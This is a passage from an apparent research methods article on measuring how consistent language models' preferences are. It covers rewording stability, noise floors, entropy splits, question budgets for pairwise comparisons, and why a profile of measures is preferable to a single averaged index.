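Measures that reward decisiveness penalise honest indifference. The candid respondent describes itself accurately but does as badly as the coin-flipper on every measure except calibration. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) raises a related objection about people, that forced comparisons treat choices made under conflict or indifference as firm judgements. In one of its examples, a participant decides whether a kidney should go to someone who would live 10 more years and has one dependent, or to someone who would live 20 more years and has none. The participant found the choice hard because both considerations mattered, not because of indifference.

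A test can avoid the penalty by accepting "no preference" as an answer and checking whether the model gives it consistently. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked 16 chat models 175 open-ended questions, 20 times each. Another model sorted the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold together. A model that said every time that it had no preference would count as holding one position. The chat models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. However, Graham and colleagues had chosen questions with high stakes or clear answers, so the result is weak evidence about close preferences. They also warn that a good score doesn't guarantee that a model is coherent. A model that refused every question would also get a perfect score.

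Stability under rewording conflicts with sensitivity to relevant differences, since a respondent can most easily ignore irrelevant changes by ignoring all changes. Each test of stability therefore needs a matching test in which the answer should change. Suppose a researcher improves the losing option enough that it ought to win. The stable respondent changes its answer 82% of the time, compared with 18% after a paraphrase, a difference of 64 points. The saturated respondent changes its answer 0% of the time in both tests.

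Averaging can improve the fit of a utility model while hiding instability. If we average the wording-follower's answers over four wordings, its decisiveness drops from 1 to 0.375, and it appears to have weak preferences rather than four strong sets of them. Averaging over orders can also leave little to measure. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a finding that models' survey answers came close to random after researchers adjusted for order and label biases.

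Counting majorities can hide even more. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models, with five variants of each scenario. All five variants gave the same choice in 57.4% to 69.2% of cases, depending on the model. This rate is informative because five coin flips would all match only about 6% of the time. With two options and five answers, at least three must always agree, even if the answers are coin flips. The paper reports this agreement in 100% of cases and concludes that the models have "stable majority preferences".

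Researchers can keep the benefits of averaging by reporting how much of the variation comes from the wording. Graham and colleagues measure the spread of answers by their entropy, −Σ p ln p, and split it into two parts:

total spread = spread between wordings + average spread within a wording

Suppose the wording-follower picks x under two of four wordings and y under the other two. Its total spread is 0.69, the same as a coin-flipper's, but all of it is between wordings, while the coin-flipper's is all within them. With ten answers per wording, though, chance alone would put about 0.04 of the coin-flipper's spread between wordings. When Graham and colleagues applied this split to 20 factual questions with three framings each, most of the variation was within framings.

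Two measures can even show opposite trends in the same data. Hägele and colleagues had reported that models' errors become less coherent as models grow, based on the share of error that comes from variation rather than from consistently wrong answers. Graham and colleagues show that this share is roughly

(answers that differ from the model's usual answer) / (wrong answers)

If a model is right eight times out of nine, its only wrong answer is also its only unusual one, so the share is 1, the worst possible score. If it instead gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once, it has one unusual answer and eight wrong ones, so the share is 0.125. Larger models are right more often, which raises the share even if their answers vary less. On the hardest questions of an academic exam, the share was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in two of three model families,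 while four simpler measures, including the flip rate, fell in all three.

Ratios can mislead even when there are no wrong answers, as with preferences. If rewording adds 4 points of disagreement to a noise floor of 40, rewording accounts for 9% of the total disagreement. If the floor falls to 6, the same 4 points account for 40%. Reporting the added disagreement and the noise floor separately avoids this problem.

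Training a model to improve one score may not improve the others. Liu and colleagues' training made a model more transitive but no better at reversing its choice when the question was negated. Training for something unrelated can also damage consistency. Tan, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Your model organisms might be fried*, tested models trained to misbehave for research. Nearly all were less decisive than the models they came from, even when their exam scores held up. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore check several objectives when they build such models, not just whether the intended behaviour appears.

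Tan and colleagues also warn against optimising their own metrics. For example, a developer who trained only for decisiveness could end up with the saturated respondent in the table.

### Matching the measure to the question

The right measures depend on what the researcher wants to know. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes this point about the people who rate models' answers. If a rater's answers change between two sittings, the rater may have no real opinion. If they change with the framing, the rater may be forming a preference on the spot, and if they change with the order of the options, the rater may not be paying attention. A researcher who averaged the three measures could see that something was wrong but not what to fix.

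| Question | Main measures | What to report beside them |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have one ranking of these outcomes? | Cycles beyond those a single ranking would produce; accuracy on held-out pairs | Decisiveness, how close the pairs are, results for each order |
| Does wording change its choices? | Excess flips under paraphrase and under new emphasis | Noise floor on the same pairs; changes that should reverse the answer |
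| Does it care how good an outcome is? | Share of ladders that rise, minus the share that rise in reverse | Share of flat ladders, size of the dips |
| Will the ranking predict behaviour? | Correlation with behaviour in separate conversations; calibration on held-out pairs | Noise ceiling, size of the effect, similarity of the test to actual use |
| Has training damaged its preferences? | Decisiveness and repeat rate before and after | Exam scores, strength of the trained behaviour, share of "equal" answers |

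Cycle counts help little with the second question, because the model that follows the wording has no cycles. Almost every question needs repeat rates, but mainly as a baseline. If the goal is to predict behaviour, it makes sense to use fewer paraphrases and more prompts that resemble the situation in which the model will act.

Every study should report the exact prompts, the temperature, whether the model reasoned first, the number of runs, and how the researcher treated ties and refusals. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, for example, counts each unreadable answer as half a vote for each option. The refusal rate should therefore appear next to the decisiveness score. Studies should also report the score that random choices would get on each measure under the design used.

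### What 49,000 questions buy

Suppose a researcher wants to compare 50 outcomes. They form 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 pairs. Asking about each pair in two orders and four wordings, with five samples of each version, takes

1,225 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 49,000 questions

At 150 tokens per question, the model reads 7.35 million tokens and writes very few if it answers with one letter. If it writes 500 tokens of reasoning each time, it also produces 24.5 million tokens, which will usually account for most of the cost. The number of questions grows with the square of the number of outcomes, so the same design with 500 outcomes would take about five million questions.

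Published studies have used much less. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used 136 to 168 outcomes per topic and fitted its scores to a median of about 9,100 questions for each model and topic. *Pre-training interventions* made 12,500 comparisons among its 500 items. Wang and colleagues spent around $800 on 20 models, including the cost of having the models do the tasks they chose.

The number of samples per question should be the first thing to cut. Going from five to two reduces the total to 19,600. Two answers to one question give little information about that pair, but most consistency measures are averages over many pairs. In a single wording, two samples give 2,450 comparisons between repeated answers, enough to estimate a noise floor of 30% to within about one percentage point (one standard error). A single sample would reduce the total further but give no way to estimate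 the noise floor. Claims about particular pairs, such as lives in two countries, need more samples for those pairs.

Next, the researcher can test the other three wordings on a random 300 pairs instead of all 1,225. The full set in one wording takes 1,225 × 2 × 2 = 4,900 questions and the subset takes 300 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 3,600, for a total of 8,500. The subset should be random, because choosing only close pairs would exaggerate the effect of wording on the whole set.

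Dropping pairs should come last, because missing pairs hide cycles. Both orders should stay throughout, to control for position bias.

Some of the saved questions can go to tests that the original plan left out. Comparing each rung of twenty seven-rung ladders with ten outside statements, in both orders, takes 2,800 questions. Offering "equal" as a third answer on the 300 pairs, in both orders with two samples each, takes another 1,200. This brings the total to 12,500, about a quarter of the original. The added tests check for insensitivity to better options and hidden indifference, which no number of paraphrases would reveal.

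### A profile or a single index

The simplest way to report the results is a profile with one number for each measure. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) does this on a small scale by recording order consistency, transitivity and agreement across framings alongside decisiveness. The alternative is to combine the measures into one index.

An index has advantages over a profile. Someone comparing 50 models, or checking one model every day during training, can't easily weigh seven numbers each time. An index with weights fixed in advance would also prevent a developer from advertising the best score and ignoring the rest, which a profile makes easy. And if several measures are noisy signs of the same trait, their average is more reliable than any one of them.

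But the measures in the table don't reflect one trait. Suppose we put them all on a scale from 0 to 1, replacing the cycle rate r with 1 − 4r and the calibration error with one minus the error, and take a simple average:

| Respondent | Index |
|---|---|
| Saturated | 0.99 |
| Alphabetical | 0.91 |
| Wording-follower | 0.84 |
| Stable | 0.74 |
| Always first | 0.70 |
| Three rankings | 0.57 |
| Candid | 0.36 |
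| Coin-flipper | 0.30 |

The respondent with stable values comes fourth in the averaged ranking, behind one that sorts options alphabetically. Different weights could move it up, but to choose them we would first have to know which imitation of stable values to guard against. In an average, high scores on some measures can also offset a complete failure on another, and that failure is often the most important result.

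If a decision requires a single verdict, minimum standards for each measure are better than an average. A developer might require that paraphrases add no more than 3 points to the noise floor, that at least half of the ladders rise, and that cycles don't exceed the rate expected from one noisy ranking. The saturated respondent would fail on the ladders, however well it did elsewhere. The thresholds would be partly arbitrary, and the stable respondent would fail these too, because only 38% of its ladders rise when each rung has two answers. The profile would show which standard it missed, and the developer could then collect more data or use a ladder measure that tolerates small dips.
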